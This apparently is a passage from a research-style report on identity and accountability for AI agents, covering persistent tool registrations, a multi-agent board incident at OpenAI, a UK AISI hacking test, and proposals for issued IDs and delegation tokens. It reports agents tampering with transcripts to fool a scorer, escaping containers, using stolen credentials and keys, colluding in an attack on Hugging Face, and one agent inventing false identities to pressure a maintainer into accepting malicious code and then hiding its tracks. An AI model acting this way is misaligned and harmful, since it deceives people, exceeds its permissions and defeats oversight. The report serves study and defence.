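Deleting every notes file may still leave something that affects later sessions. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, points to tools that agents register by name. Suppose agent A registers a tool called "normalize_data" that writes dates as 2026-07-13. If agent B later calls "normalize_data" expecting 07/13/2026, it gets A's format, because the software matches the name without checking what the name refers to. The registration stays until someone removes it, and an ordinary log shows only a successful tool call.

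Wang planted false facts, preferences, instructions and personas, and measured how often they affected the output. In a panel of 20 models, the rate ranged from 20% to 100%. In a chain of four agents, it rose from 40% to 75% when nobody checked what each agent passed to the next. When a fresh copy of the model checked the output without seeing the contaminated context, the problem fell by a median of 36.5%.

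The evidence for long-term persistence is weaker than the title suggests. The main test lasted ten conversation turns on one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Planted preferences and instructions still had their full effect at the end, which is hardly surprising if the planted text was still in the context window. The effect of personas fell from 90% to 10%. The paper also describes a malicious plug-in that survives a restart, but Wang constructed this scenario from the design of a real framework and did not run it.

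Some results also changed between versions of *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*. The abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, reports that personas persisted without decay and that contamination tripled along a chain of agents. The later version reports a 1.9-fold rise in contamination. The study is better evidence that leftover registrations can mislead agents than of how long or how often they do so. It still gives operators a reason to clear registered tools and scheduled jobs as well as notes.

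### How investigators traced the board's messages

Wijk and colleagues connected most of the messages on OpenAI's board to particular runs by relying on transcripts that OpenAI had kept, rather than on the agents' signatures. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

The agents' keys could also have helped, though less. An investigator who found a private key in a transcript would know that every message signed with it came from that run or from someone who had copied the key. But an outsider who could see only the board could have used the signatures to group CDA23's messages, not to learn which company had started CDA23.

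Tracing also requires transcripts that agents can't rewrite, but at least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed clear interest in tampering with theirs. Some eventually broke out of their containers and replaced part of the software that ran their commands, so the transcript could show one command while a different one ran. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST".

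Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of such spoofing in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests, and the reasoning they saw was about fooling the automated scorer, never people. They can't rule out better-hidden cases. The board gave them a second record to compare with the transcripts, so an agent would have had to change both to hide a message completely.

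Even a complete set of transcripts is useful only once investigators know whose agents were involved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed after the first signs of trouble before OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The agents had sent some of their requests through a hacked computer rented by another company's customer, so a request's apparent origin could point to the wrong party.

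Shutting down a model can make it harder to investigate. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved in an incident and see whether they behave the same way in similar situations. The investigators couldn't do this with HPIM because OpenAI had locked it away. That was a sensible precaution, but OpenAI could presumably still let someone run the model in a sealed environment.

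### False identities in a British test

The agents on OpenAI's board used keys to stop others from posing as them, but agents that AISI was testing in the same month created identities to deceive a person. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, most in one sustained effort by a single agent.

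That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code.

AISI hadn't told the agents to deceive anyone, so the false identities count as uninstructed. But it had given them open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking, and it hadn't told them to avoid manipulating people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear unsolvable to the agent within the rules. AISI doesn't think the faulty prompt fully explains the behaviour, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

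AISI ended every run within an hour of its security alert on 28 July, but the agent's material stayed on GitHub, which hosts the project, and AISI had to work with GitHub to remove it. An agent had also left public messages that offered to work with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. For those agents, the messages served as memory and the accounts as an identity, even though nobody had copied a key. Anyone who judged an account by its history could have mistaken several runs for one person.

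It is also unclear whose agent this was. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* reports that Anthropic confirmed its agent was responsible for the false identities. Anthropic made the model, but AISI wrote the task, chose the settings and ran the agent. The maintainer might have had good reason to contact Anthropic or AISI, but the accounts named neither.

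### Identity that somebody issues

Alternatively, a developer, employer or registry could give an agent its identity and record who is behind it. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan (2024) proposes an ID for each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, with information that people dealing with the instance can look up. Chan compares this to identifying a particular Boeing 747 while also having information about all 747s. After an incident, investigators could start from the ID, and other people could use it to find out whom to contact to have a faulty system stopped. Chan considers IDs most useful where an agent could have large effects, for example when it moves money or contacts people.

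Other proposals link an agent to the person it acts for. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) extends two systems that many websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets a program act on someone's account without their password, and OpenID Connect adds information about who that person is. Neither was well suited to agents that start other agents and work long after their user has left. Otsuka and colleagues explain that companies that use OAuth unchanged tend either to let the agent reuse the user's token, which makes its actions look like the user's, or to give it a key with far too much access.

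*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a token that names both the user and the agent. If Dana asks an agent to book a flight, the airline's records would show that agent 41 made the booking for Dana. Agent 41 might then ask agent 52 to find a hotel. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) requires the hotel's system to check the whole chain of delegation back to Dana and forbids agents from passing on more permission than they have. It also calls for a way to cancel a delegation and advises against shared passwords.

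*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a formal result that one unverifiable agent in such a chain undermines the checks on every agent after it. Otsuka and colleagues found no standard for these chains. They describe a draft by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, as early-stage.

Companies have moved faster on narrower problems, especially payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) summarises several schemes. Google's scheme ties a user's signed approval to the contents of one transaction, so an agent can't use approval for one purchase to make another. Visa's lets a merchant verify which agent it is dealing with, and one from OpenAI and Stripe standardises how agents complete a purchase. The paper itself proposes checking each request against an organisation's current record of who may approve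 what, then issuing a single-use credential. In principle, this check would have caught the false permission for refreshments, because it doesn't rely on the agent's memory.

Salesforce sells identities for agents that work inside a company. Dotson (2026) reports in *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory* that a user can let an agent read account details and draft an email but require a person to review the email before the agent sends it. Dotson argues that responsibility still falls on the person using the agent. An issued identity makes that person easier to find, but it doesn't determine how much blame they deserve for an action they never expected.

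Few of these schemes have much of a track record yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concludes that it is too early to say whether identity frameworks for agents will be effective or practical at scale.

### Testing issued identity on OpenAI's board

| Form of identity | What it ties together | What it could have done on the board | How agents could have got round it |
|---|---|---|---|
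| A key the agent made | messages signed with that key | exposed the accidental impersonation | by not checking signatures |
| An ID for each run | a run and the organisation behind it | led staff from a message to the run to stop | by using someone else's account |
| A token naming user and agent | an action, an agent and the person who allowed it | let a service reject work that no person had authorised | by working where no service checks |
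| Limited permissions | an agent and its allowed actions | stopped agents from creating folders | by hiding text in requests they were allowed to make |
| A signed payment approval | a user and one purchase | nothing, as the agents weren't buying anything | not applicable |

An ID for each run would have been the most useful of these. If Artifactory had required one and stored it with every folder, agents couldn't have posted under a false name by mistake, and staff could have identified a writer without searching the transcripts. But labels wouldn't have stopped the agents from writing to one another, and more reliable names might even have helped them work together.

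Limited permissions would have been harder to get right than the table suggests. OpenAI could have blocked the method PHASEONE10841 used for the main board by letting agents download packages but not create folders. But agents started the other July board by requesting web pages with invented names, which Artifactory then stored, and an agent that could only download could still have done this. To prevent that too, OpenAI would have had to restrict which addresses agents could request, or stop Artifactory from showing one agent's requests to another.

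Outside OpenAI's systems, the agents could have avoided using their IDs. They got into Hugging Face partly with other people's credentials, so an ID check based on those credentials would have identified the wrong people. Credentials that work only with a private key on the owner's machine would have been harder to misuse. In the British test, an agent that wanted to pass as a human contributor would have left its ID off. An ID helps there only if the website requires one from agents and can tell which accounts belong to agents. GitHub apparently couldn't tell in time.

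The agents could also have attacked the issuer. They had already stolen the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator credentials, and an agent that steals an issuer's signing key can produce any number of valid identities. The issuer therefore needs to run somewhere the agents can't reach.

The main advantage of issued identity is that the issuer can revoke it. On 13 July, Hugging Face cancelled the credentials the agents were using. One agent considered making a new token, found it had no access to the system that makes them, and decided to wait. Another told the board that its token was now invalid and that this line of work was over. CDA23's signing key had no issuer who could cancel it.

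### Whether agents should verify one another

There are good reasons to let agents check one another's identities. The accidental impersonation on 13 July set off an action that nobody intended, and an agent that manages a power supply or a payment system could do much more damage by obeying the wrong message. Agents that check signatures can also reject orders from strangers, which Ash failed to do.

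Reliable identities could also make shared memory safer. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai et al., 2026) describes a store in which agents confirm each other's entries. Once enough agents have confirmed an entry for a particular use, others can use it without checking it again. In a test with up to 90 agents and no people, none of the malicious entries the researchers tried to inject directly reached that status, and new agents with access to the store did significantly better on unfamiliar telecom tasks.

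The system counts only one confirmation per identity, and its guarantees assume that an attacker can obtain only a limited number of identities. Keys that agents make for themselves don't impose that limit. If an entry needs 20 confirmations, an attacker could generate 20 key pairs in a few seconds and supply all the confirmations, although other agents might still object to the entry. An issuer could prevent this by giving each agent only one identity.

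Issued identities can reduce privacy. If Dana's agent uses the same ID to book a doctor and apply for a job, the clinic and the employer could compare records and learn more about her than either needs to know. OpenID Connect already lets an issuer give each website a different identifier for the same user, and agents could use the same method. The issuer could still link the identifiers, which is necessary for tracing an agent after an incident but also makes the issuer's records a tempting target. Rules about who may search those records, and why, would matter as much as the cryptography.

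Verification may also make collusion easier. Agents that can recognise one another can track who honours a bargain and exclude those that don't. The agents that guarded each other's files were already trading favours without signatures, but signatures would make such trades safer in a larger group. Still, the attack on Hugging Face shows that agents don't need verified identities to collude. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined it. This was nearly two days before CDA23 posted its key. Many joined out of a general inclination to help their peers.

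Signatures could have made the attack harder to interrupt from inside. Before 13 July, an OpenAI staff member who understood the board could have typed a HOLD in a coordinator's name, and some agents would probably have obeyed. If the agents had come to require signatures on every order, they would have rejected the forged HOLD. CDA23's policy mentioned only GO orders, so the forgery might still have worked. To avoid relying on forgery, an operator could put a public key in its agents' standing instructions and tell them to obey any stop order signed with the matching private key. The agents could then check that the order was genuine, but the operator would still need a way to end their runs if they ignored it.
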